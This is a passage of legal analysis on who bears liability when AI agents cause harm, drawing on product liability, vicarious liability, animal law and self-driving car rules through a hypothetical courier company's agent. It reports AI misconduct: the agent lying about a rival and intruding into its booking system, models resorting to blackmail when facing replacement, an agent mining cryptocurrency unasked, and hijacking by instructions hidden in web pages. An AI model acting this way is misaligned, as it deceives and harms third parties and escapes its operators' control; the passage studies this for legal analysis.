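Matthias's lift changed its own settings after installation, which he took as a reason not to hold the manufacturer responsible. Under the Directive, a manufacturer that could still update such a lift could not use the timing of the change as a defence. The stranded executive's claim would still fail, because a missed meeting is not a kind of damage the Directive covers.

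A manufacturer's control does not extend to another company's component merely because the manufacturer made it technically possible to connect one. Nor is the manufacturer liable when the owner fails to install a safety update it supplied. It can also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The Expert Group wanted to abolish this defence for new digital technologies. Legislators kept it but made it harder to use by requiring the manufacturer to show that the defect stayed undiscoverable for as long as it had control, not just on the day of sale. Member states may exclude the defence in some circumstances. A developer arguing that no one could have foreseen what its AI system did would most likely rely on this defence.

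The rival cannot use any of these rules, because only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the loss of data not used for work. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the Directive with the terms of the bank JPMorgan, under which customers bear the losses its AI agent causes. A company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable without fault for injuries to people but not for lost money. European legislators' most detailed definition of control therefore applies to harms that an agent with a mailbox rarely causes.

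### From the person in the car to an authorised company

Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as self-driving only if the government has authorised it, and a company, called the *authorised self-driving entity*, must take responsibility for the way it drives. A person in the car who could take over is the *user-in-charge*. While the car drives itself, she cannot be guilty of an offence that arises from the way it drives, though she remains responsible for matters such as insurance. The car may signal her to take over, but she becomes responsible for the driving again only after enough warning.

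The Act relies mostly on regulation, although Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) presents it as making the manufacturer or software developer directly liable for driving offences. Officials can fine the authorised company, order changes or withdraw the authorisation, and the company commits a crime if it gives false safety information or withholds information it should disclose. An earlier statute, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, deals with compensation. The insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible for the accident.

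Interface would extend the principle to AI agents by sorting them into five levels of autonomy. At the lowest levels, the agent performs narrow tasks under close supervision and the user keeps most of the liability. At the highest, the agent decides and acts with little human involvement, and developers and providers bear more of the liability.

The analogy works well for a consumer who asks a ready-made agent to order groceries, because she is much like a passenger. It is less convincing for the courier company, because one identified company is responsible for how a self-driving car drives, whereas a business can assemble an agent from one firm's model, another firm's software and its own permissions. Interface divides the parties into a developer side and a user side, and the courier company belongs to both. Greater autonomy does take direction away from the user, but the developer does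 not necessarily gain what the user loses, because some of that direction passes to whoever sets the agent's limits and some is no longer exercised by anyone.

### Moral crumple zones

The user-in-charge's immunity guards against what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest human may take the blame despite having had very little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew, who were used to letting it fly, suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about the pilots' mistakes.

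The death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, fits the idea closely. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed her as she walked her bicycle across a road. US accident investigators found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and intervene, but she was looking at her phone. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

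Uber had set the system's limits, and Vasquez's only control was the brake. Investigators named her inattention as the immediate cause of the crash and Uber's poor safety culture as a contributing cause. Uber paid compensation to Herzberg's family in a settlement, while Vasquez, its employee, received a criminal record.

Businesses that deploy agents could easily repeat the pattern. The standard precaution is to have a person approve the agent's actions. If the courier company had one employee approve 400 letters a day, it would have a signature on every letter and someone to blame, but it would gain little control over the letters. A power to intervene should count as control only to the extent that the person has the information, time and authority to use it.

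### Makers who give up control

A developer can also design and train an AI model and then lose the power to stop it. A model's *weights* are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers publish the weights. They then cannot see what people do with their copies, restrict that use or take the copies back. Users can also retrain a copy to remove behaviour the developer put in, including its refusals.

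The Directive deals with part of this situation by excluding free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A business that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for its defects in the developer's place, and anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then markets it counts as its manufacturer. The case of a large company that publishes weights as part of its business is harder, because supplying a product free of charge can still be commercial. Such a company can release an improved version whenever it likes but can't install it on copies that others hold. The courts will have to decide whether that counts as an "ability to supply" updates.

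Courts have dealt with software that its makers could no longer change. Tornado Cash is a cryptocurrency *mixer*, which pools many people's deposits so outsiders cannot easily match them with withdrawals. It runs on *smart contracts*, programs stored on a blockchain that execute automatically. In 2020 its developers made it permanently impossible for anyone to change the main ones. The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in 2022, after North Korean hackers used it to launder stolen funds, and a group of users sued.

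In *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024), a federal appeals court ruled for the users. The statute let the Treasury block foreign "property", and the court held that the unchangeable contracts were not property because nobody could own them, control them or exclude anyone from using them. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The court was interpreting a sanctions statute and did not decide whether the people who wrote the code were answerable for its use.

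That question came up in the prosecutions of the developers. In New York, prosecutors charged Roman Storm, one of the founders, arguing that he and his partners had kept running a business around the contracts, including the website most customers used to reach them. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of conspiring to launder money and violate sanctions. In September 2025 he asked the judge to overturn the conviction. The operator of an ordinary mixing service has less room to dispute control. Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* describes an appeal by Roman Sterlingov, who ran such a service. The judges considered where the government could try him and whether the forensic evidence linking him to the service was reliable.

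A Dutch court gave less weight to the absence of control. In May 2024 it sentenced another Tornado Cash developer, Alexey Pertsev, to 64 months in prison for money laundering, and he appealed. The judges reasoned that the system worked as its makers had designed it, and that the makers should have built in a way to act against abuse if they had wanted to be able to do so.

The Dutch reasoning has some force for open weights, because a developer decides to give up control while it still has it. The day of release is the developer's last chance to set limits, and a court can ask what it had tested and what it knew by then. But the smart contracts do the same thing with every deposit, so their makers knew exactly what each use would do. A model developer doesn't know what each use will produce, so its responsibility for any single output is weaker.

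### Who controlled the courier's agent

Suppose the developer hosts the model on its own computers and the courier company pays to use it. The four kinds of control then divide as follows.

| | Model developer | Courier company | Employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | None over this task | Could have required approval of each step | Chose the goal but not the means |
| Limit-setting | Training, built-in refusals, conditions of use | Mailbox, network access, approval rules | Wording of the instruction |
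| Intervention | Could suspend the account, but would rarely know in time | Could switch the agent off, if someone was monitoring it | Could stop the task, if watching |
| Risk control | Maintains the model and earns fees from its use | Chose to pursue customers with an agent and keeps the business won | None beyond the job |

The courier company had control in every sense except the one its denial relies on. It was the frontend operator, and its choices about the mailbox and the network mattered most to what happened. The developer, a backend operator, had real influence over how truthful the model was but could not know which booking systems the agent was entitled to enter. The employee had the least control but is the most likely to be blamed, having typed the instruction.

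A different technical arrangement would divide control differently. If the company had downloaded the weights and run the model on its own computers, the developer could not have suspended anything, and its only influence would have come from training the model and deciding to publish the weights. If the developer had instead sold a finished agent whose network access customers could not restrict, much of the company's control over the agent's limits would have shifted to the developer, and the rival would have had good reason to sue both.

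## Employees: an employer's liability for another person's wrong

The courier company had several kinds of control over its agent, but it owes the rival money only if a legal rule makes that control enough for liability. Roman law had an early rule of this kind. It treated slaves, who were human beings, as property, and nobody could sue them. When a slave stole or damaged something, the victim sued the master, who could either pay or hand the slave over. The jurist Gaius explained in the second century that a slave's wickedness should not cost the master more than the slave himself. But a master who had known of the wrong and could have prevented it had to pay in full. For a slave's business debts, the master's liability normally stopped at the value of the *peculium*, a fund that he let the slave manage. Neither arrangement would help the rival much, because the courier company could hand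 over a copy of its agent and keep using the original, and the agent has no fund.

### How vicarious liability works

Modern employers answer for their staff without those limits. According to Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, a claimant in a common law country has to establish three things:

1. The defendant employed the person who did the harm. Courts have extended this to some relationships that closely resemble employment.
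2. That person committed a tort, such as negligence or assault.
3. The tort happened in the course of the employment.

If a courier company's driver carelessly hits a cyclist on the way to a delivery, the cyclist can sue the driver, the company or both. The company is vicariously liable even if it chose and trained the driver well. If it pays, it can in principle recover the money from the driver, because he is still the wrongdoer. If he had borrowed the van for a weekend at the seaside, he would have been "on a frolic of his own", in the traditional phrase, and the company would not be vicariously liable. It probably still would be if he had only made a short detour to buy lunch.

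Judges and scholars usually justify the rule on three grounds. The employer profits from the work, so it is fair for it to bear the accidents that come with it. The employer can prevent some accidents by choosing, training and supervising its staff, and liability gives it a reason to do so. It can also usually pay when the employee cannot, or insure itself and pass the cost on in its prices.

These grounds would justify too much on their own, since a rich company can afford to pay for almost anything. In *Bazley v Curry* (1999), the Supreme Court of Canada warned that employers would become involuntary insurers if nothing connected the wrong with the job. It required a connection known as *enterprise risk*, meaning that the job must have materially increased the risk of the kind of wrong the employee committed. The employer need not have been careless or have foreseen the particular wrong.

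### Employees who do wrong on purpose

An employer's liability is harder to justify when an employee does wrong deliberately and against orders than when a driver is careless while trying to deliver parcels.

*Bazley* was such a case. An employee of a residential care home had sexually abused children there, and the court held the organisation liable because the job had given him intimate, parent-like authority over them. The court decided *Jacobi v Griffiths* the other way on the same day. A youth club's programme director had abused children he met through work, but the club ran group activities with volunteers present, and he had to lure the children to his home. In Huberman's reading, the club had given him little more than an opportunity to abuse them.

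In the United States, lawyers often start from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law by the American Law Institute. Under the Restatement, employees act within the *scope of employment* when they perform assigned work or engage in conduct subject to the employer's control. They act outside it when they pursue a separate course of conduct that they do not intend to benefit the employer in any way. A salesman who lies to close a deal is within the scope because he lied for the company's benefit. US courts use a similar rule to convict companies of crimes.

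Not every US decision fits this test. In *Ira S. Bushey & Sons v. United States* (1968), a drunk Coast Guard sailor returning to his ship turned some wheels on the wall of a drydock, and the ship fell against the dock. His act served no apparent purpose, but the court held the government liable because damage by sailors coming and going was a characteristic risk of keeping a ship there.

The leading English case on employees with a grudge is the UK Supreme Court's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants* (2020). In July 2013 the supermarket chain Morrisons gave Andrew Skelton, a senior IT auditor, a verbal warning for minor misconduct, which he resented. 12KBW's *WM Morrison Supermarkets plc v Various Claimants*, a barristers' commentary, describes him as a "super user" whose role gave him access to staff names, addresses, bank details and salaries. That November he copied payroll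 data onto a USB stick, and he later put it on a file-sharing website and sent it to newspapers. Local Government Lawyer's *Supreme Court rules on vicarious liability for data breach* reports that a criminal court sentenced him to eight years in prison.

Thousands of staff sued Morrisons, and two lower courts held it vicariously liable. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Skelton's job included handling the data and passing it to the company's outside auditors, but publishing it was not part of his "field of activities", and it was not enough that the job had made the leak possible. His motive also counted, because he was pursuing a vendetta against his employer rather than trying to further its business. Four years earlier, the same court had held Morrisons liable for a petrol station attendant who beat up a customer. The judges in Skelton's case explained that the attendant had at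 least purported to act for the company when he ordered the customer to stay away.

Skelton's access resembles the permissions that companies give AI agents. *Morrison* suggests that broad permissions alone would not make an employer vicariously liable for whatever someone does with them, though the employer might still be negligent for granting them.

### Independent contractors

A company that hires an independent contractor, such as a plumber or a haulage firm, is generally not liable for the contractor's torts. To tell contractors from employees, Canadian courts ask whether the worker is in business for himself. They look at how much control the hirer has over the work, who supplies the equipment, whether the worker hires helpers, and who bears the financial risk and stands to profit.

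The reasons for vicarious liability mostly support holding the contractor itself liable, because it profits from its own business, chooses its own methods, and can insure itself and include the cost in its prices. Hirers remain liable for their own carelessness, such as choosing an obviously incompetent contractor. As exceptions, they can also be liable for harm the contractor causes when the hirer's duty is non-delegable or the work is especially dangerous.

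If the test is control over method, an AI agent that receives a goal and works out the means looks like a contractor. That would be an unfortunate result, because the more freedom a company gave its agent, the safer the company would be from claims. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, quotes a critic's warning that operators could escape liability "by failing to control the AI programs they operate".

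The other factors give a better answer. The courier's agent has no business, equipment or money of its own, and everything it earns goes to the company. Courts excuse people who hire contractors partly because the victim can sue the contractor instead, but here there is no independent business behind the agent to sue. The firm that built the model is a more plausible contractor, particularly if it sells a finished agent as a service and runs it on its own computers. The courier company could then argue that it had hired another business to win back the customer, but this argument would fail if the company itself set the agent's goal and permissions, as it did here.

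### Proposals to treat AI systems like employees

Lior (2020) argues in *AI Entities as AI Agents* that AI systems are *judgment-proof* agents, meaning that they have no money to pay what a court orders, and that the people who control them should be strictly liable for the damage. She relies on *respondeat superior* ("let the master answer"), the usual American name for an employer's vicarious liability. Her argument is partly economic. A negligence rule encourages people to be careful each time they use a system, while strict liability also makes them consider how much to use it, because they pay for the accidents that care does not prevent.

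Lior would let courts decide case by case who the *principal* is, meaning the person for whom the agent acts, based on who supervised, monitored and could direct the system. One of her examples is a security robot that ran over a small child at a shopping centre. If the shopping centre owned the robot and chose its route, the shopping centre would be the principal. If the designer also knew of a malfunction and did not update the software, the designer and the shopping centre would both be principals, and the child's family could recover full damages from either. This approach is flexible, but a company could not be sure before an accident whether it was the principal, which makes insurance and contracts harder to arrange.

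Huberman keeps more of the traditional structure. He would hold a *deployer*, either the machine's user or its distributor, liable if the machine did something in the course of its deployment that would be a tort if a human did it. He calls such machines "pure legal agents". Their conduct could make the deployer liable, but they would have no rights or duties themselves. He leaves open whether the user or the distributor should pay, which he thinks should depend on policy reasons outside his theory. That is a large omission for the courier's rival, who needs to know which company to sue.

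Kolt is more cautious, and uses agency law as a guide to what legislators and courts might do rather than applying it directly to AI agents. The Restatement makes principals liable for wrongs they authorised or later approved, and for their own negligence in selecting, training, supervising or otherwise controlling an agent. Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. Given how unpredictable these agents are, he doubts that the rule should cover only foreseeable harm. To divide liability among the companies involved, he would consider who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right.

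A rule about careless selection or supervision holds the principal liable for its own fault, so it is not vicarious liability. It would help the rival if the courier company had skipped testing or left the agent unmonitored, but not if the company had taken every sensible precaution. Vicarious liability, unlike negligence, covers that last case.

### Whether an AI system can commit a wrong

Vicarious liability separates control from authorship, but every ordinary case still has a human author. An employee chose to hit the customer or publish the payroll data, and the employer is liable in addition to that employee. With an AI agent, the operator would be the only defendant, and the agent would have broken no legal duty because it has none. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce therefore rejects vicarious liability for the acts of AI systems in English law.

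Legal personality may matter less here than the Taskforce's position implies. Nobody could sue a Roman slave, yet Roman lawyers readily said that he had committed theft. English law has also held an employer liable when the victim could not sue the employee. In *Broom v Morgan* (1953), a woman fell through a trapdoor that her husband had carelessly left open at the pub where they both worked. Wives could not then sue their husbands in tort, but the Court of Appeal allowed her claim against their employer. The analogy is imperfect because the husband owed his wife a duty of care and was only immune from her claim, whereas with an AI system there is no underlying claim to be immune from.

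Huberman replies by treating the machine's wrong as a legal fiction. He draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who observed that the best way to predict a chess computer's next move is to assume that it knows the rules and wants to win, not to read its code. Dennett calls this the *intentional stance*. Huberman thinks judges could take it too, without deciding whether machines really have beliefs or aims, because negligence law mostly evaluates outward conduct anyway. If a self-driving car goes through a stop sign and hits a pedestrian, a court can ask whether a reasonable driver would have stopped. Nobody has to search the software for a defect, which requires experts and is very expensive.

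The fiction works well for driving but less well for the false letter, because many torts involving lies require proof that the speaker knew the statement was false or did not care whether it was true. Outward conduct alone does not always prove that. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, otherwise criticizes vicarious liability for AI but sees little difficulty on this point. He argues that a system able to pursue ends in service of its goals can have an intention in the legal sense, whether or not it is conscious. He thinks that if an AI agent hired a hitman, a court could fairly easily treat that as an intentional tort.

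Lior drops the requirement of an underlying wrong. She accepts that a principal who answers for an AI system is technically *primarily* liable, because the principal shares no one else's liability. The label can affect whether an insurance policy covers the claim. Dropping the requirement also changes what she has to justify, because an employer pays for its staff's torts, not for every harm they cause. If a driver hits a cyclist without being careless, no one is vicariously liable. Without that requirement, Lior's rule is closer to strict liability for keeping a dangerous animal than to employment law. Huberman keeps the requirement because he regards liability for all harm that machines cause as foreign to tort law.

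### What counts as careless for a machine

If the filter stays, courts need a standard of care for machines. One suggestion is to compare an AI system's error rate with that of competent people doing the same work. Ramakrishnan shows how this can become circular. Suppose most good doctors use a particular model to diagnose an illness, and it gets a diagnosis wrong. The model's error rate will match the profession's because the profession relies on it, so the model can never count as negligent.

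For some tasks, there is no suitable person to compare an AI system with. Ramakrishnan imagines a general-purpose assistant that runs a house, malfunctions and burns it down. A court could compare the assistant with other AI systems, but would have to decide whether these should share its model, its computing power or only its type of work. He sees no principled way to choose. Kolt finds another problem in the Restatement's rule that agents with special skills must meet a higher standard. If the rule applied to AI, large developers might leave specialist agents to smaller firms that would build them less safely.

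These difficulties are smaller in the courier case. People have written sales letters for a long time, and a reasonable salesperson does not tell a customer, without evidence, that a competitor is insolvent. The difficulties will grow as agents take on work that no person does, or do familiar work at a scale no person could manage.

Ramakrishnan's deeper objection is that courts would judge the wrong party. In one example, a user asks a model whether a mushroom is edible, and the model wrongly says yes. If the model made the answer up, a court might call it negligent. But if it took the answer from a faulty database supplied by its developer, it might have behaved reasonably, and the developer would escape vicarious liability despite causing the mistake. In another example, a user shows signs of being suicidal to one model and a week later gets dangerous information from a different model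 on the same website, which had no warning of the risk even though the developer did.

Vicarious liability for a model's conduct could also distort what developers spend money on. A developer could train the model to refuse suspicious requests for help with cyberattacks, or could check users' identities before giving them access to the model's cyberattack capabilities. The rule would encourage the developer to spend on training, even if identity checks prevented more harm.

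These examples make a convincing case against replacing negligence with vicarious liability. As Ramakrishnan acknowledges, they are weaker when a claimant can use both, although the skewed incentive would remain. They are also mainly about developers. A deployer such as the courier company has fewer ways to shift a failure from the agent to another part of its operation.

### Losses that negligence does not cover

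Ramakrishnan thinks vicarious liability has a real advantage on one point. US negligence law generally does not compensate pure economic loss unless the parties had a special relationship. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), accountants carelessly prepared a report on a client's finances, and a lender that relied on it lost money. The New York court rejected the lender's negligence claim. Ramakrishnan offers the analogy of a stock trader whose escaped parrot repeats plausible market tips. Someone who buys shares on the parrot's advice and loses money cannot sue the trader for negligence, even if the loss was foreseeable.

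He then imagines a model that defrauds an innocent person to keep its user's online business profitable. Under the ordinary rule, the victim would recover nothing in negligence from a developer that carelessly released the model, just as with the accountants. Ramakrishnan calls this a "remedial black hole". Vicarious liability could give the victim a remedy, because someone who commits fraud is liable for financial losses and the developer would be liable for the model's fraud.

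This is close to the courier case, in which the rival lost money but suffered no injury or property damage. In the United States, a negligence claim for such a loss could fail no matter how careless the companies had been, which is probably the best practical argument for vicarious liability.

Ramakrishnan would still prefer to change negligence law. He wants developers to owe a duty of care when their models cause economic or emotional harm by behaving much as a serious human wrongdoer would. He also proposes a *malfunction* rule, under which such behaviour would be enough to put the case before a jury without further evidence of carelessness. These changes could also apply to a testing company that had missed the danger or a firm that had supplied bad training data, neither of which is plausibly the model's employer. But the victim would bear the loss if a jury found that the developer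 had taken reasonable care, whereas vicarious liability would make the developer pay even then.

### Whether the courier's agent was outside its job

If a court accepted the comparison with employment, it would readily hold the company liable for the letter. The company told the agent to win back a customer, and the agent lied to the customer to do so. A salesman who did the same would still be doing his job, though badly. The Restatement and *Morrison* lead to the same result.

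The intrusion is a harder case because the company had no right to enter the rival's booking system and never asked the agent to do so. An English judge might place the intrusion outside the agent's field of activities, just as publishing payroll data was outside Skelton's. But Skelton wanted to hurt his employer, whereas the agent was still pursuing the customer. In the United States, that purpose would probably bring the intrusion within the scope of employment.

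Huberman would ask whether intrusion is a characteristic risk of the task. He gives the example of a car that experiments with saving energy, starts its engine in a closed garage and kills someone with carbon monoxide. That death may fall outside the characteristic risks of driving. A few years ago, an agent breaking into a competitor's system might have seemed just as freakish. After the agent intrusions of 2026, a company that gives an agent a commercial goal and open internet access would struggle to argue that intrusion falls outside the characteristic risks of the task.

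Lior argues that nothing an AI agent does can fall outside its principal's liability, because it has no interests of its own and its typical fault is "excessive loyalty". Ramakrishnan's counterexample is an agent that goes online to buy party supplies and defrauds a stranger in an unrelated exchange. He thinks calling the fraud part of the agent's job would strain the doctrine. The coding agent that attacked a software maintainer in February 2026 also makes Lior's claim look too strong. Its post read more like a personal grudge than excessive loyalty, although writing a blog was part of the work its operator had given it.

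The courier company would have its best argument if an outsider had hijacked the agent, for example by hiding instructions in a web page that it read, because the agent would then have been serving somebody else's purpose. Lior treats a hacker as the agent's temporary principal. Since hackers are hard to find, Lior would usually place liability next on the designer or manufacturer, because the owner can do little to prevent hacking. That reason is less persuasive for a company that chose which web pages its agent could read and what the agent could do afterwards. The rival could still sue such a company for its own negligence, if the rule on economic loss did not bar the claim.

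## Animals: a keeper's liability for behaviour nobody chose

An employer's liability for its staff depends on an employee having committed a wrong, and it is doubtful whether an AI agent can commit one. Animal law requires no wrong, and it is the clearest existing case of control without authorship. A dog that bites a postman has broken no legal duty, and its keeper probably didn't want it to bite, but the keeper may still have to pay. Roman owners could hand over the animal instead, as they could a slave, but modern keepers cannot.

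### Wild species and known tendencies

English common law classed animals as wild or domestic by species. Keepers of wild animals, such as bears, were strictly liable for the harm the animals did, while keepers of domestic animals, such as dogs, were strictly liable only if they knew the animal had a dangerous tendency. American lawyers often call the rule for domestic animals the "one-bite rule", although an owner who has watched a dog lunge at strangers may know enough to be liable before it bites anyone. Many US states have since passed statutes that make owners liable for dog bites even if they didn't know the dog was dangerous.

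A wild animal's good record did not protect its keeper from liability. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a small dog frightened a circus elephant, which knocked over a booth and injured a woman inside. The judge thought this elephant was no more dangerous than a cow, but he held the circus liable because elephants as a species count as wild.

The *Animals Act 1971* replaced the common law rules in England and Wales but kept the division. A *dangerous species* is one that people do not commonly domesticate in the British Islands, and whose adults are likely to cause severe damage unless someone restrains them, or to do severe damage if they do any. The keeper of such an animal is liable even if they took every precaution and had no idea that it was dangerous. For all other species, section 2(2) makes the keeper liable only if three things are true:

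1. The animal was likely to cause that kind of damage unless restrained, or any such damage was likely to be severe.
2. That likelihood was due to characteristics that the species does not normally have, or has only at particular times or in particular circumstances.
3. The keeper, or an employee in charge of the animal, knew of those characteristics.

A dog that attacks everyone has an unusual characteristic, while a bitch that snaps at people when she has puppies has a normal one that appears only then.

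### The runaway horses

One night in August 1996, something badly frightened three horses in a field in Devon, and nobody ever found out what it was. The horses pushed over an electric fence and a wooden one, ran for about a mile and reached a dual carriageway, where one of them crashed into the car of Hossein Mirvahedy, a hotel manager on his way home, and seriously injured him. The trial judge rejected his claim that the owners, Andrew and Susan Henley, had been negligent about the fencing.

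In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held the Henleys liable anyway. Litigation Letter's *Liability for panicking horses* reports that the vote was three to two. Any horse may bolt when it is terrified, so the judges had to decide whether a keeper could be liable for normal behaviour. The majority held that a keeper could, because horses are dangerous in this way only when they are in a blind panic, which is not their usual state.

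Lord Nicholls, one of the majority, saw policy arguments on both sides. People who choose to keep an animal know its risks and could fairly bear them, but the ordinary risks of common animals might also be something everyone has to accept as part of life. He thought Parliament had already chosen between these arguments. He also conceded that very little dangerous behaviour would fall outside the Act on this reading. One exception he gave was a cow that stumbles and falls on someone, because cows are heavy at all times and in all circumstances.

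Judges have called the subsection "opaque", "tortuous" and "oracular". *Liability for Animals* (Mulheron, 2016) reports that the government consulted in 2009 on changing the Act, but that no legislation followed. Anyone adapting the subsection for AI should probably borrow its ideas but not its wording.

### What a keeper must know

A keeper can be liable without knowing anything bad about the particular animal. In *Welsh v Stokes and Another* (2007), a sensible horse with no history of misbehaviour reared and fell on its rider. The Court of Appeal held that the keeper needed to know only that horses in general rear in such circumstances.

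That court set a limit in *Ford v Seymour Williams* (2021). Lisa Ford, a groom, was riding a horse called Tommy when he reared, fell on top of her and died a few minutes later. The trial judge found that Tommy had suffered a catastrophic internal failure, probably of the heart. Ford's employer accepted that he would have been liable if Tommy had reared out of disobedience. The veterinary experts agreed that a dying horse might rear, but the riding experts had never known it to happen, and there was no evidence that the employer had either. Ford lost because a keeper must know of both the behaviour and the circumstances that bring it out.

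The judges rightly denied that this turned the rule into one of negligence, since a keeper who has the knowledge is liable however careful they were. But it does make liability depend on a cause that may be hard to prove. Civil Litigation Brief's *Proving Things 256* (2025) describes a claim that failed because the rider could not prove that the alleged characteristic and its trigger had caused her fall. Claimants would face the same difficulty with an AI agent if nobody had recorded what it was doing.

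### Who is the keeper, and what defences there are

A keeper is anyone who owns an animal or has it in their possession, so an animal can have more than one keeper. If a child under 16 owns it, the head of the household is also a keeper. DWF, the defendants' solicitors, describe a ruling on keepers in *Bull v Helps and Helps* (2024). Under that ruling, an owner is a keeper even when far away, but someone who only has possession must be in active control of the animal at the time of the accident. In DWF's account, the defendants were a couple who kept a woman's horses on their land and had sometimes brought one in for her in bad weather. She was handling that horse herself when it kicked her, so the couple were not its keepers.

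Owners stop being keepers when someone else takes over, for instance by buying the animal. A keeper who loses or abandons an animal remains responsible until someone else becomes its keeper. Taking in a stray to return it or to prevent damage does not by itself make someone its keeper.

The keeper is not liable if the damage was wholly the victim's fault or if the victim voluntarily accepted the risk. Employees do not accept a risk voluntarily just because it comes with the job. Trespassers usually cannot claim for harm by an animal on the premises, unless keeping it there as a guard was unreasonable. A victim who was partly at fault receives less compensation.

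The Act contains no defence of reasonable care or of interference by a stranger. If a burglar lets out a dog that its owner knows to be savage, the owner can still be liable for the bite. If the same rule applied to AI, the courier company could not use its best argument under employment law, that an outsider had hijacked the agent.

### The German and French rules

Section 833 of the German Civil Code makes an animal's keeper liable if it kills or injures someone or damages property, whether or not the keeper knew of any dangerous tendency. German courts justify this by the unpredictability of animals, the same feature that AI defendants cite as an excuse. But the section makes an exception for domestic animals that serve the keeper's occupation or livelihood. A farmer whose cow causes an accident is not liable if he proves that he supervised it with reasonable care, or that care would not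 have prevented the damage, but a family with a pet dog has no such defence. Copying this exception for AI seems the wrong way round, because the courier company could escape liability by proving care, while someone who ran an agent as a hobby would be liable however careful they were.

Article 1243 of the French Civil Code makes the owner of an animal, or whoever is using it at the time, liable for the damage it causes, even if it has strayed or escaped. French courts hold liable the person who had the power to use, direct and control the animal, so a borrower can be liable instead of the owner. That person can generally avoid liability only by proving that the victim was at fault or that an unforeseeable and unavoidable outside event caused the damage. The article isn't confined to injury and property damage, so it would help the courier's rival, which lost only money, more than the German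 rule would.

*The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (2019) gives the usual justification for strict liability, that someone has created a source of danger and can control it. A keeper's control consists mostly of fences, leads and the decision to have the animal at all. The courier company had the same kind of control over its agent.

### Treating an AI agent like an animal

Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, proposes a new law for AI agents based on the Animals Act. In one of his scenarios, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money", and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people online to run it. Krook compares releasing such an agent to letting loose a wild animal. The user would be the keeper, and would be strictly liable for the harm if they knew the agent was of a dangerous kind (for example, because it lacked safeguards) and then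 lost control of it.

Krook points out a weakness in his own proposal. If an agent has never done anything dangerous before and its failures are random and sporadic, the user could not have known about them and would not be liable.

Krook's version merges two rules that the Animals Act keeps separate. The keeper of a tiger is liable even without knowing that the animal is dangerous, so the worry about warning signs arises only if agents are more like horses. They probably are, since businesses now use them routinely, which is roughly what domestication means here. Krook is also writing about crime, whereas the Act only makes keepers pay compensation.

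*Welsh* removes much of Krook's worry as far as compensation is concerned, because a keeper who knows how the species behaves can be liable without having seen this particular animal behave that way. The Act treats sub-species and varieties as species, so a court applying it to AI could ask what people knew about agents in general or about agents built on one particular model.

### Whether published reports give the keeper knowledge

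Developers now publish a good deal about how their systems misbehave. Krook cites an Anthropic experiment in which an AI system threatened to reveal an affair, and a paper from Alibaba on an agent that tried to mine cryptocurrency during training without being asked. The Anthropic experiment comes close to what *Ford* requires, because Anthropic described the circumstances as well as the behaviour. Models resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement or when their goals conflicted with the company's.

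It is less clear that a business knows something because a developer has published it. In *Ford*, vets thought a dying horse might rear, but their view did not count as the employer's knowledge. A finding deep in a model's test report, which only specialists read, is much like the vets' view. The agent intrusions of 2026 are closer to what every rider knows about frightened horses. If the employee in charge of the agent had read the test report, the company could not plead ignorance, because that employee's knowledge would count as the company's.

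Liability would depend largely on how generally a court described the tendency. *The Reasonable Person Standard for AI* (2024) draws on a US case about a worker who was cleaning a machine with petrol near a gas heater. A rat ran out of the machine, caught fire at the heater and ran back, causing an explosion that killed the worker. His employer was liable because using petrol near a flame is obviously dangerous, even though the fire started in an unusual way. The same reasoning would apply to a type of model known to be erratic. Abungu (2026) argues similarly in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* that developers should not escape liability for injuries merely because the chain of events was new or complex.

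Both works are about negligence, and English judges have been less generous under the Animals Act. In *Sofia Schoultz v Vicki Ball & Ors* (2022), another case about a horse on a main road, the High Court rejected the argument that any level of fear in the horse would be enough. "Agents sometimes misbehave" would probably be too vague as well, but "agents may get round access controls that block their goal" is specific enough for a company to act on.

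A rule that depends on knowledge also rewards businesses for staying ignorant. If a developer tests thoroughly and publishes the results, its customers become liable for the behaviour it found, while customers of a developer that tests little can say they had no warning. Legislators could reduce the problem by presuming that a business knows whatever the developer has published about the model it uses. They could also presume that developers know anything proper testing would have revealed, although that would bring back much of the inquiry into carelessness that strict liability is supposed to avoid.

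### Breeders, copies and new versions

Alexander and colleagues think holding dog owners liable works well because owners know that dogs can bite and how to prevent it, whereas AI systems are less predictable. That difference is a reason for caution, but German law shows that unpredictability can also justify strict liability.

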